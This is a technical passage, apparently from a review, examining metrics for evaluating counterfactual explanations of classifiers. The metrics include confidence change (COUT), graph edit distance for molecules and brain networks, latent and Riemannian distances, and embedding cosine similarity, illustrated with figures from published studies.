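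Explainers with similar flip ratios can have very different COUT scores. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) introduces an explainer that uses one image to find a direction of change in a latent space, then moves every other image along it. On the age task of CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the classifier decides whether a face is young or old. The explainer flipped 96.0% of these predictions with a COUT of 0.295, while the published figures for DiME, the diffusion-based explainer, were 97.0% and 0.562. COUT can also vary between tasks for the same explainer. On chest X-rays, the *Global Counterfactual Directions* explainer flipped 91.1% of predictions about fluid around the lungs, with a COUT of 0.413, and 91.4% of predictions about lung opacity, with a COUT of 0.217.

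### DiME and ACE on the age task

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that DiME flipped far more predictions than ACE on the age task but had a much lower COUT. Two years earlier, Jeanneret and colleagues had compared the same explainers on the same task and found that DiME had the higher COUT.

| Paper | Explainer | Flip ratio | COUT |
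|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | DiME | 94.55% | −0.334 |
| Qiao and colleagues | ACE | 63.45% | 0.057 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | DiME | 97% | 0.562 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | ACE (two versions) | at least 95% | 0.398 and 0.530 |

The first two rows are consistent. If the probabilities of "young" and "old" add up to 1, DiME's COUT implies an average target-class probability of about 0.33 along the way, compared with 0.53 for ACE. DiME's flips could come late, as in the second row of the four-batch example, plausibly because of where it changes the image. Jeanneret and colleagues observe that DiME alters much more of the image than ACE does, including parts such as the background that should stay the same. ACE restores the original pixels outside the region chosen for editing. If many of DiME's largest pixel changes are irrelevant to age, the first batches will have little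 effect on the prediction. The averages can't confirm this, but the curves for individual images would show whether it is true.

Qiao and colleagues read the negative score differently, as a sign that the classifier lacks confidence in DiME's flips. That doesn't follow from the formula, since the late edit in the example also had a negative score and ended at a probability of 0.95. To show that the classifier was unsure, they would need to report the final probabilities.

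The disagreement between the two papers is harder to explain. Both used a DenseNet-121 classifier, and Qiao and colleagues took its weights from the earlier work. DiME's other results are close in the two papers. Its flip ratio differs by less than three percentage points, and its FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, was 18.7 in the earlier paper and 17.8 in the later one. But its COUT differs by 0.9, on a scale that spans only 2 points. My best guess is that the two teams calculated COUT differently, perhaps in how they grouped the pixels or which scores they recorded.

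For ACE, the images probably differed too, since its flip ratio fell by more than 30 percentage points. Explainer settings can change the flip ratio by that much. With its default settings, DiME flipped 41% of predictions on CelebA-HQ, and Jeanneret and colleagues raised this to 97% by strengthening the term that pushes towards the target class.

The sign of COUT also changes between papers on a task with horses and zebras, this time for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues reported −0.25 at a flip ratio of 81% for one version of ACE and −0.45 at 47% for the other, while Qiao and colleagues reported 0.10 at 77%. Sobieski and Biecek copied their DiME and ACE results from earlier papers, so their figures can't resolve the disagreement on the age task. I wouldn't use COUT to rank DiME and ACE until someone runs both through one published implementation.

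### Why a larger change may not be a better one

The largest possible Δ for an input is 1 − p(y'|x). An edit can add up to 0.98 if the target probability starts at 0.02, but only 0.55 if it starts at 0.45. An explainer tested on confidently classified inputs can therefore score higher than one tested on borderline cases, so comparisons need the same inputs for every explainer. Khorram and Li kept only the inputs for which every method in their comparison found a counterfactual, which makes the averages comparable but may remove the hardest cases.

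An explainer that stops as soon as the prediction flips will also produce a small Δ by design. If we treat the toy bank's score as a probability of approval, the £45,000 proposal has a Δ of 0.75 and the £49,000 proposal has a Δ of 0.95, but the applicant would prefer the £45,000 proposal. Baia and Cavallaro handle this by treating confidence and similarity to the original as competing aims. They discard any counterfactual if another is at least as good on both and better on one. They then select the three remaining counterfactuals that differ most from one another.

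Differences in calibration make it risky to compare Δ across classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% belong to the predicted class, but many classifiers are overconfident. If an edit moves the logit difference from −2 to 2, the target probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so Δ is 0.76. Dividing all the classifier's logits by four leaves every prediction and the flip ratio unchanged, but the probability then rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and Δ falls to 0.24. Measuring the change in logits doesn't solve the problem, because that change also shrinks, from 4 to 1.

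A high score can also come from changing features that the user wants to preserve. Qiao and colleagues propose an explainer that penalizes changes to features that accompany a class without causing it. On a smile task, the flip ratio and COUT both fell steadily as they raised the penalty. They conclude that many of the earlier flips relied on shortcuts, and that the lower-scoring counterfactuals were more faithful to the real causes of the class. The penalty may suit someone who wants to know what makes a face a smiling one, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses should prefer the version that exposes the shortcuts.

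Finally, an adversarial edit can produce a very large Δ. Take the linear classifier from the first section, with 784 pixels and weights of about 0.5, and suppose that its total is the logit difference and starts at −2. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the total raises the target probability from 0.12 to 0.87. Changing every pixel by 0.02, which is still hard to see, raises it to 0.997. COUT doesn't detect the problem either. All the pixels change by the same amount, so their order is arbitrary and the logit difference rises evenly from batch to batch. The 0.02 edit gets a COUT of about 0.46, higher than one of the two scores that Jeanneret and colleagues reported for ACE on the age task. A larger Δ from f itself is therefore no evidence that an edit is meaningful, though a surrogate classifier might reject such a flip.

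## Graph edit distance: counting changes to the input

The flip ratio and the change in confidence both come from the classifier's output, so neither measures how much the explainer changed the input. For graphs, the most direct way to measure this is to count the changes.

The standard measure is the graph edit distance. It allows six kinds of edit: inserting, deleting or substituting a node, and inserting, deleting or substituting an edge. A substitution changes the type of a node or edge, for instance from carbon to nitrogen or from a single bond to a double one. Each edit e has a cost c(e), and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest sequence of edits P that turns x into x':

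GED(x, x') = min over P of Σ c(e), summed over the edits e in P

If every edit costs 1, known as unit cost, the distance is the smallest number of edits that will do the job.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The number of edits between two graphs depends on how we pair their nodes, which have no names to match them by. If two molecules each contain six carbon atoms, for example, no label shows which carbon in one corresponds to which carbon in the other. Two graphs with 25 nodes each allow 25! pairings, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The atoms' elements rule out most of these, and a computer can often search the rest if the molecules are small. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing impractically fast as the graphs get larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

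Computing graph edit distance is at least as hard as deciding whether a map contains a round trip that visits every town once, which is an NP-hard problem. Suppose a map has n towns joined by m roads, and we compare it with a ring of n towns and n roads. At unit cost, the distance between them is at least m − n, because that many roads must be deleted. It is exactly m − n only if deleting roads alone can leave a single ring through all the towns, which means the map contains such a round trip. A fast method for graph edit distance could therefore be used to solve the round-trip problem by computing one distance.

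### When the nodes keep their numbers

The difficulty disappears if we already know which node corresponds to which. In *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, Abrate and Bonchi (2021) worked with brain scans of 101 children under nine, 49 of them with autism. They represent each brain as a graph of 116 nodes, one for each region in a standard atlas, with an edge between any two regions whose activity is strongly correlated. Each node represents the same region in every child, so only the edges can differ. If E is the set of edges in the original and E' the set in the counterfactual, the distance is the size of their symmetric difference, |E Δ E'|, which is the number of edges that occur in one graph but not the other.

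Measuring the distance is then easy, but finding the nearest counterfactual is still hard. With 116 regions, there are 6,670 possible edges and 2⁶⁶⁷⁰ possible graphs. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) cites a proof, separate from the one about measuring distances, that minimising graph counterfactuals is also computationally hard. Abrate and Bonchi use a two-stage search that changes edges at random until the prediction flips, then undoes as many changes as it can.

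The second stage greatly reduces the measured distance. For one classifier, about a fifth of the first counterfactuals were 400 or more edits away, even when the search used data from other brains to choose promising edges. After the second stage, a search without those data came within 20 edits for 90% of the children. An explainer that never undoes edits can therefore get a poor edit distance even if it found the right ones, because it also made hundreds of unnecessary ones.

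Atoms in different molecules have no built-in correspondence, but an explainer that edits x can keep the original numbering, so that atom 7 of the counterfactual is atom 7 of the original, perhaps with a new element. Counting the differences under this pairing can overestimate the exact edit distance but never underestimate it, because the exact distance is the minimum over all possible pairings, including this one.

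### Several distances for one molecule

Papers normalise these counts in different ways. Bechtoldt and Bender divide the number of edge changes by the number of original edges, |E Δ E'| / |E|, which other papers call the modification ratio. Their edge score is 1 minus this ratio, or 0 if that is negative. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (Abrate, Preti and Bonchi, 2023) divides the number of edge changes by the number of edges that occur in either graph, |E Δ E'| / |E ∪ E'|. Neither ratio counts changes to node or edge types, so Bechtoldt and Bender add a node score, the share of nodes whose type stays the same, and an edge-type score, the share of surviving edges whose type stays the same.

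We can compare them on nitrobenzene, a small molecule. It consists of a benzene ring (six carbon atoms joined by "aromatic" bonds) and a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygens). Not counting hydrogen atoms, which chemists usually leave out of drawings, it has nine atoms and nine bonds.

| Edit | Exact distance (unit cost) | Edge changes | Divided by \|E\| | Divided by \|E ∪ E'\| | Node score | Edge-type score |
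|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a ring carbon with nitrogen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Cut off the nitro group | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the nitro group to the next ring carbon | 0 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the six aromatic bonds into single bonds | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Moving nitrobenzene's nitro group to another ring carbon takes two edits under the explainer's atom numbering, one bond deleted and one inserted. But all six ring positions are equivalent, so the result is still nitrobenzene and the exact graph edit distance is zero.

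The two ratios differ only when an explainer adds edges. If it replaced all nine of nitrobenzene's bonds with nine others, the first ratio would be 18/9 = 2 and the second 18/18 = 1. Normalising makes graphs of different sizes comparable, but it hides how many edits a person has to read. One edge is 11% of nitrobenzene's bonds but about 0.15% of the 665 edges in an average brain network from the autism data.

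### A broken ring with all its bonds

Replacing one carbon in a benzene ring with nitrogen has an edit distance of 1 and an edge-only distance of 0, yet the result is no longer a benzene ring. (With hydrogens included, the edit distance is 3, because the new nitrogen has no room for the hydrogen that the carbon carried, and that atom and its bond must go too.)

Such edits are common. On the Benzene dataset, where the classifier decides whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, Bechtoldt and Bender report that 74.9% of GDCE-I's flips neither inserted nor deleted an edge. In one example, GDCE-I removed a benzene ring by replacing a carbon with nitrogen, and in another it created one by replacing a nitrogen with carbon. These are good explanations because they change what defines the class. An explainer that can only edit edges can't produce them, and an edge-only distance can't distinguish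 them from the unchanged molecule.

The typical edit was less tidy than those examples. GDCE-I kept 88.2% of atom types on this dataset, so it replaced two or three atoms in a molecule of 20. Only 28.6% of the counterfactuals obeyed the rules of chemical bonding. The highest possible share was 89%, because the dataset cuts some molecules short. Of the counterfactuals that obeyed the rules, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring as required.

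On TWITTER, where the nodes are words, GDCE-I had an edge score of 0.957 and a node score of 0.496, meaning it kept nearly all the links but replaced about half the words. The edge score alone would make these edits look small.

UCExplainer is the most extreme example of this problem. It had a perfect edge score of 1.000 on all four datasets because it never inserted or deleted an edge, but it also changed few predictions on most of them (see the earlier table of flip ratios). Bechtoldt and Bender attribute the perfect score to the atoms that it marks as several elements at once, which fool the classifier. With the classifier that takes bond types into account, UCExplainer flipped 55.8% of predictions on Benzene. But after Bechtoldt and Bender converted its outputs into legal graphs, only 45.9% of atoms and 36.9% of surviving bonds still had their original type, and none of the counterfactuals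 was a possible molecule.

### The distance depends on the classifier

C2Explainer's modification ratio on Mutagenicity was 0.084 with the classifier from its own paper and 1.390 with Bechtoldt and Bender's shared classifier. Deletions can contribute at most 1 to this ratio, so C2Explainer must have added, on average, at least 39 new edges for every 100 original ones. In a second comparison, where Bechtoldt and Bender changed only the classifier, the ratio rose by a factor of 15.3. The ratios changed little for the other explainers for which they give figures. CF² went from 0.600 to 0.604, GDCE-I from 0.344 to 0.343, and D4Explainer from 0.429 to 0.384. C2Explainer doesn't always make large edits with the shared classifiers, as it changed only about 9% of edges on Benzene.

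For brain networks, too, the distance depends on the classifier. Abrate and Bonchi used one search method to explain four classifiers of the autism data, and the median distance ranged from 3.8 edits for one classifier to 134 for another. They suggest using this distance to choose between classifiers when explanations matter as much as accuracy, because they consider a classifier with closer counterfactuals easier to interpret.

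That is true if the short list of edits describes something the classifier has learned. But a prediction that flips after four edits may just be fragile. Abrate and Bonchi draw an edge wherever the correlation between two regions is in the top 10%. If they had chosen the top 11%, the average network would have had about 67 more edges, which exceeds the median distance for three of their four classifiers. This doesn't prove that the predictions would flip, because it also matters which edges change. But many of the counterfactuals are closer to the original network than the same scan's network would be with a slightly different cutoff. Comparing them with random edits of the same size would help to interpret them.

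### Arbitrary costs

If every edit has a weight of 1, replacing a ring carbon in nitrobenzene is as large an edit as cutting the bond that attaches the nitro group. If changing an atom has a weight of 2 and changing a bond has a weight of 1, cutting off the group is the smaller edit, and with the weights reversed it is the larger. Chemistry doesn't determine the right weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and they make swapping chlorine for bromine, its close chemical relative, as large a change as swapping it for carbon.

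*Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines changes to the connections, atoms and bond types into one weighted sum. Bechtoldt and Bender report separate scores instead. They argue that a single distance is misleading because many explainers can edit only edges, while theirs also edits atoms and bond types. Separate scores avoid the choice of weights, but they don't rank the explainers when one preserves more edges and another more atoms. On Mutagenicity, for example, UCExplainer kept every edge and 75.4% of atom types, while GDCE-I kept 65.7% of edges and 89.2% of atom types.

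An average distance also depends on which counterfactuals it includes. He and colleagues average only over those that flip the prediction. On Mutagenicity, their explainer LLM-GCE, which uses a large language model to suggest edits, flipped every prediction at an average distance of 56.31. When they counted only chemically stable counterfactuals, the success rate fell to 13.5% and the average distance to 1.75. The average fell because the second count leaves out most of the explainer's larger edits. As with the transfer rate, a fair comparison should use the same molecules for every explainer, or at least report the success rate beside every distance.

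### Equal counts, different meanings

Two edits of the same size can produce very different results. Replacing a ring carbon in nitrobenzene gives another ordinary molecule, while cutting the bond to the nitro group splits the molecule in two. On Benzene, C2Explainer and GDCE-I had almost identical edge scores, 0.910 and 0.915, but 9.2% of C2Explainer's counterfactuals obeyed the rules of chemical bonding, compared with 36.0% of GDCE-I's. Part of this gap may arise because C2Explainer doesn't assign types to the bonds it adds, and Bechtoldt and Bender treated them all as single bonds.

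A smaller edit can produce a worse counterfactual. On Mutagenicity, the stronger steering that raised GDCE-I's flip ratio also raised its edge score from 0.606 to 0.726, meaning the edits got smaller. Over the same range, the share of successful counterfactuals that obeyed the bonding rules fell from 0.852 to 0.776, so more of them weren't valid molecules.

The number of operations is also a poor measure of change when a single operation can alter much of the input. One version of Sarvmaili's explainer cuts a molecule at a single bond and keeps one of the pieces. Because a cut might remove a single atom or half the molecule, Sarvmaili also limits the loss to 35% of the atoms other than hydrogen. Another version deletes individual bonds, up to a fixed limit. It found a counterfactual for between 4.8% and 67.6% of molecules, depending on the dataset, but for at least 98.9% of them it also found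 a set of deletions within the limit that left the prediction unchanged. So even when an edit is small, we know little about whether it affects the prediction. Sarvmaili also warns that limiting edits doesn't make them meaningful to an expert.

Abrate and colleagues argue that people may prefer a larger edit if it is better organised. Their explainer CLI adds and removes whole cliques, groups of brain regions that are all connected to one another. Its counterfactuals are further from the original than those of a method that changes single edges. For one child whom the classifier labelled as autistic, the single-edge method scattered its changes across most of the brain's lobes. CLI removed connections only in the frontal lobe and put most of the new ones in the posterior fossa, which contains the cerebellum, so a neuroscientist can summarise its changes in a sentence. The argument is plausible,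 but it rests on worked examples and not on a test with neuroscientists. It also suggests that the right unit for counting may be a group of edges, in which case CLI's edits are small.

### What people can do with a list of edits

Despite these problems, each unit of an edit distance refers to a change someone can name, an advantage that more abstract measures lack. For one patient in the autism data, Abrate and Bonchi found a counterfactual at distance 2. Removing one particular connection and adding a missing one would have led the classifier to label the patient as typically developing. The distance here is the length of the explanation, which consists of two statements.

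A list of edits is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can apply the two changes and see whether the prediction flips. Someone who knows the subject can also check whether the edits are in the right place. Chemists have long known that a nitro group on a benzene ring often makes a molecule mutagenic. Bechtoldt and Bender selected 116 molecules that contained this structure and that the classifier labelled mutagenic. GDCE-I flipped the prediction for 115 of them, and 93.0% of its counterfactuals altered the structure. In one case, it replaced the nitro group's nitrogen with sulphur.

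Abrate and Bonchi ran a stricter check on a classifier whose workings they knew. The classifier counts the connections within two sets of brain regions and separates the classes with a straight line, so they could calculate the best counterfactual geometrically. Their search came within 1.83 edits of it on average. Across many counterfactuals, the regions edited most often were exactly those in the two sets.

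Edit counts can also reveal failures that other tests miss. He and colleagues compared LLM-GCE with an older graph explainer called CLEAR (unrelated to the image method of the same name), which flipped every prediction on Mutagenicity. Some of CLEAR's counterfactuals also passed the test for chemical stability, but most of those were sets of unconnected carbon atoms, which break no bonding rules. Their average distance from the original was 406, compared with 1.75 for LLM-GCE's stable counterfactuals.

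Whether anyone can act on the edits depends on what the graph represents. A chemist can try to make the molecule with sulphur in place of nitrogen and test whether it still causes mutations. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, a survey by Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), describes a refused credit-card applicant who learns which transaction relationships to change. Nobody can add a connection between two regions of a child's brain, but a neuroscientist can look for the same difference in other children.

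## Latent distance and embedding cosine similarity: closeness in a learned space

Photographs and paragraphs have no units as convenient as a molecule's atoms and bonds. Shifting a portrait one pixel to the left changes almost every pixel value, but people still see the same portrait. Researchers therefore often run the original input and the counterfactual through an encoder and compare the resulting lists of numbers. They hope the lists differ a lot only when the inputs differ in ways people care about.

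Two comparisons are common. If E is the encoder,

latent distance = ‖E(x') − E(x)‖

embedding cosine similarity = E(x) · E(x') / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x')‖)

The bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Latent distance is 0 for identical codes and has no upper limit. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Papers usually use the term "latent distance" when E belongs to a generative model, which also has a decoder D. The encoders used for cosine similarity often have no decoder.

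### Whose encoder?

The encoder used to measure latent distance may be part of the explainer itself. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) trains an autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce their input. The search starts at E(x) and changes the code in small steps until f gives the decoded input a probability of about 0.5. For one bank customer, this cut the predicted risk of default from 94.6% to 48.5%. The counterfactual had a smaller loan ($12,600 instead of $22,000) and a better credit score (656 instead of 589), but also a different income, a different debt ratio and a higher interest rate. The explainer changed all five numeric features for each of the 1,000 test customers, and a reader couldn't tell this from the latent distance alone. The paper measured how typical the new feature values were, how many features changed and how long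 the search took, but didn't use latent distance as a score.

Even a latent distance of zero doesn't guarantee an unchanged input. Autoencoders reproduce their inputs imperfectly, so an explainer that doesn't change the latent code returns the reconstruction D(E(x)), which may show a slightly different face.

The encoder may instead be part of the classifier being explained. Many classifiers compute the logit as a linear function w · h(x) of the last hidden layer's activations h(x). A counterfactual that raises the logit from −2 to 2 must move h by at least 4/‖w‖, even if it barely changes the image. Changing a feature that the classifier ignores, such as eye colour in a smile classifier, may not move h at all. Distance in this space therefore partly measures the prediction change again, and it can completely miss a change of identity.

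The remaining option is an independent encoder, trained for another purpose and not used by the explainer or the classifier. Only this kind gives separate evidence of how the edit changed the input, and its usefulness depends on which features it learned to represent.

### Scoring an explainer on its own objective

If an explainer minimises some distance, it will probably do well on that distance, whether or not its counterfactuals look anything like the original. Zaher and colleagues give a clear example with REVISE, an older explainer that searches a latent space but penalises the pixel distance between the original and the decoded image. They compared it with their own explainer, PCG, on animal photographs:

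| Distance from the original (lower is closer) | REVISE | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| Features of an ordinary network | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Features of a network that resists adversarial changes | 2.70 | 0.31 |

Of the five explainers tested, REVISE was the closest by pixel distance but the second furthest by distance on the resistant network's features. The same thing happened on human faces and plant leaves.

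PCG could have had a similar advantage, because it minimises distance in the features of a resistant network. Zaher and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the last two rows with networks that were not used in the search. The last row may still favour PCG, because the two resistant networks were trained similarly. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and PCG's distance in that row is half of REVISE's.

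Latent distances are also hard to compare between explainers that use different generative models, because latent distance has no natural unit. If a model's codes are all multiplied by ten and its decoder first divides them by ten, the model produces the same images, but every latent distance is ten times as large. A table that ranks explainers by distance in their own latent spaces may therefore reflect only the scale of the codes.

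### Measuring length by what the decoder does

Equal distances within a single latent space can also correspond to very different changes in the input. Suppose the code for a loan application is one number z, and the decoder turns it into an income of 30 + 5z² thousand pounds. Moving from z = 0 to z = 1 covers the same latent distance as moving from z = 2 to z = 3, but the first move raises the income by £5,000 and the second raises it by £25,000.

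Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, correct for this with a Riemannian metric, a rule that gives the cost of a small step separately for each place and direction. At each code z, the Jacobian J(z) records how fast every output feature changes as each latent number changes. The metric is

M(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

and a path γ that runs through the latent space from time 0 to time 1 has length

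L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ'(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ'(t) ) dt

where γ'(t) is the path's velocity. The expression under the root is the squared speed at which the decoded output moves, so L is the distance that the output travels. The Riemannian distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. In the loan example, J is 10z, and the two moves have lengths of 5 and 25, which are the changes in income in thousands of pounds. The choice of unit for the codes no longer matters either, since multiplying them by ten divides J by ten.

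The straight line between two codes may also cross a region where the decoder never saw any training data. Pegios and colleagues built a small example of this, with data on a wavy surface that has a hole in the middle. An ordinary gradient search in the latent space went straight through the hole. To prevent this, they use a decoder with two outputs, a mean μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), and add the movement of both:

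M(z) = J_μ(z)ᵀ J_μ(z) + J_σ(z)ᵀ J_σ(z)

The uncertainty is small near the training codes and rises steeply away from them, which adds length to any path through a region without training codes. The shortest paths therefore go around such regions where possible.

Pegios and colleagues use the metric to steer the search, and then score the results by ordinary distances between the input features, which avoids the home advantage that REVISE had. On census records, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the figures after a fixed number of steps were:

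| Search | Steps | Distance from original | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Riemannian | 50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Riemannian | 100 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on distance | 50 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Riemannian, with the same penalty | 100 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The 0.40 makes the Riemannian search look better than it was, because the averages include only counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, and the search had so far flipped only 70%. After 100 steps, its flip ratio had nearly caught up with the ordinary search's, at about a third of the distance. But most of that gap in distance disappears if the ordinary search is penalized for moving away from x. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the Riemannian search still finds noticeably closer counterfactuals at a slightly lower flip ratio. Its flips were also less confident at equal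 numbers of steps, though Pegios and colleagues report that its counterfactuals were still closer when compared at equal confidence.

The correction depends on the quality of the decoder and of the distance it starts from. If σ stays small inside the hole, the path through it is still measured as short. Pegios and colleagues say that existing methods for getting reliable uncertainties from this kind of model work only in low-dimensional spaces, and their own codes had five numbers. The metric above also measures the decoder's output by plain feature differences. That makes sense for incomes, but for images it has all the faults of pixel distance, such as treating a slightly brighter background as a larger change than a new smile.

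One can replace the plain differences with differences in a network's features. Pegios and colleagues tried this with the last hidden layer of the classifier being explained. On a second dataset, about credit risk, their search had to move further from the original than the decoder-only version to reach the same confidence. Zaher and colleagues object that an ordinary classifier's features are vulnerable to adversarial changes, so a path that looks short in them may lead to an adversarial example. PCG therefore uses a network that resists such changes.

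### What the cosine ignores and what inflates it

The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, although the distance between them is 2. This difference matters if a vector's length carries information, as it can when the classifier takes the embedding directly as input. For example, a linear classifier that computes the first entry minus 2 gives (1, 0) a logit of −1 and (3, 0) a logit of +1, so the prediction flips even though the cosine similarity is 1.

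Now take (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), and the similarity becomes

(6·5 + 5·6) / (√61 · √61) = 60/61 ≈ 0.98

The distance between the arrows is √2 before and after, but a large component that they share now mostly determines the angle between them. Real encoders can produce such components. For example, if every image in a dataset is a centred portrait, part of each embedding may encode that shared format.

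Subtracting the mean embedding of a large reference set removes the shared part. If that mean is (5, 5), then (6, 5) and (5, 6) go back to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity returns to 0. The reference set has to be much larger than the pair being compared, because subtracting the mean of just two different embeddings always gives a similarity of −1. For example, the mean of (6, 5) and (5, 6) is (5.5, 5.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

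What counts as shared also depends on the reference set. Subtracting the mean of all portraits makes similarity depend on what distinguishes one portrait from another. If the set also contains cars and landscapes, two strangers' faces may still have high similarity even after subtraction.

### Image similarity with SimSiam

The most common embedding score for counterfactual images is S³ (SimSiam Similarity), which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced with ACE. For portraits, they took the cosine similarity between embeddings from a face-recognition network (discussed in the next section). A face network doesn't work for street scenes or animals, so they replaced it with SimSiam, which is trained on unlabelled photographs to give similar embeddings to two randomly altered copies of the same photograph.

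To check the new score, Jeanneret and colleagues applied both encoders to the same portraits and added pairs of random images for reference. The last two rows below, which are not theirs, show each score s rescaled to (s − r)/(1 − r), where r is the score of the random pairs, so that 0 means "as similar as two random portraits". The rescaled score equals the similarity after subtracting the mean embedding if all embeddings consist of the same shared part plus individual parts of equal length at right angles to it, and the individual parts of random pairs are unrelated on average.

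| | Smile, SimSiam | Smile, face network | Age, SimSiam | Age, face network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.434 | 0.265 | 0.434 | 0.265 |
| DiME | 0.940 | 0.673 | 0.938 | 0.660 |
| ACE | 0.988 | 0.894 | 0.942 | 0.774 |
| DiME, rescaled | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| ACE, rescaled | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Two unrelated portraits have an S³ of 0.43, so a score of 0.94 indicates less similarity than it appears to. Rescaling corrects for this baseline, but the two encoders still give different results. On the age task, DiME and ACE score almost the same with SimSiam but clearly differently with the face network. The shared component therefore can't be the whole explanation, and SimSiam seems to be less sensitive to the changes DiME makes to a face.

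Jeanneret and colleagues call the two scores equivalent because both rank the candidates in the same order, but this is weak evidence. One of the four candidates was the random pairs, which any reasonable score would rank last. The other three were DiME, ACE and an unfinished version of ACE. Three candidates can be ranked in only six orders, so the scores could easily agree by chance on one task, and the second task used the same explainers. The check supports using S³ to tell a good explainer from a poor one, but not to choose between explainers whose scores differ only in the third decimal place.

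High cosines are also hard to interpret because they bunch together near 1. On a set of driving scenes, DiME had an S³ of 0.934, and the two versions of ACE scored 0.995 and 0.998. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by only 0.064, but they correspond to angles of about 21 and 4 degrees.

S³ scores from different tasks aren't comparable. ACE scored above 0.90 when it changed zebras into horses or horses into zebras. When it changed one cat breed into another, one version of ACE scored 0.85 and the other 0.78. The higher scores don't mean that a horse resembles a zebra more than a Persian cat resembles an Egyptian one. They may be partly due to ACE failing more often on the zebras and horses, since a failed edit can leave the picture almost unchanged. In both tasks, the version of ACE that flipped more predictions had the lower S³.

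Papers disagree on what S³ measures. Luu and colleagues list it under sparsity, although a faint change to every pixel could leave it near 1. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) treats it as a separate requirement, similarity of representation. Farid and colleagues classify it under validity because of its strong negative correlation with the flip ratio, reported in the first section. But if closeness and validity conflict, a measure of closeness should correlate negatively with the flip ratio, so the correlation seems a poor reason to classify S³ under validity.

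### Image–text encoders

Some encoders embed images and text in one space, so that a photograph of a car is close to the word "car". Baia and Cavallaro use one such encoder, OmniBind, in their privacy explainer, which edits the classifier's input embedding without producing an image. The similarity score is therefore computed in the same space the classifier uses, and there is no counterfactual image to help judge whether the score is reasonable.

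The explainer removes a concept by subtracting a vector of length 1 from the photograph's embedding, so every candidate is exactly 1 away from the original and latent distance can't rank them. Cosine similarity can, but it gives higher scores to explanations that remove concepts that aren't in the picture. If the embedding x also has length 1, and its cosine with the concept's vector is a, the similarity between x and the result is √((1 − a)/2). This is 0.71 for a concept unrelated to the photograph (a = 0) and 0.59 for one that the photograph clearly contains (say a = 0.3). The difference is a good reason to check separately whether each concept occurs in the image, as Baia and Cavallaro do.

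The scale of cosine similarity also depends on the encoder. Baia and Cavallaro found that thesaurus synonyms of "car" had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 under OmniBind, which is lower than the similarity of two random portraits under SimSiam. A threshold such as "at least 0.8" is therefore meaningful only alongside the encoder's name and its scores for some familiar pairs.

### Edit distance and embeddings in text

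In text one can count edits and compare embeddings on the same counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did both. They asked ten language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, to classify a text and then to edit it minimally so that their own answer would change. One task was to judge whether a film review is positive. The other was to judge whether one statement follows from another. They measured

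edit closeness = 1 − (edit distance between x and x') / (length of the longer text)

and the cosine similarity between embeddings from MPNet, an encoder for sentences.

An example from their prompts shows why the two measures might differ. A review calls a film dull and predictable and says it "failed to engage the audience". One counterfactual calls the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", while another keeps the original ending but changes "failed" to "managed". Word-level edit closeness is 0.36 for the first and 0.73 for the second, although both turn the same bad review into a good one.

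The second counterfactual illustrates a prompt that makes the model list the words behind its decision and then change as few of them as possible. Over the 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt gave the highest edit closeness of the three prompts in 15 cases, but the highest embedding similarity in only 6. For some models the two measures moved in opposite directions when this prompt replaced the basic one:

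| Model and task | Edit closeness | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, statements | 0.833 → 0.886 | 0.876 → 0.840 |
| Llama 8B, statements | 0.760 → 0.802 | 0.766 → 0.721 |
| Qwen 14B, reviews | 0.805 → 0.816 | 0.966 → 0.924 |
| Llama 70B, reviews | 0.883 → 0.916 | 0.974 → 0.982 |

The measure therefore affects which prompt counts as keeping the text closest to the original. Kalyvas and colleagues describe the edits from this prompt as more minimal, specifically in edit distance.

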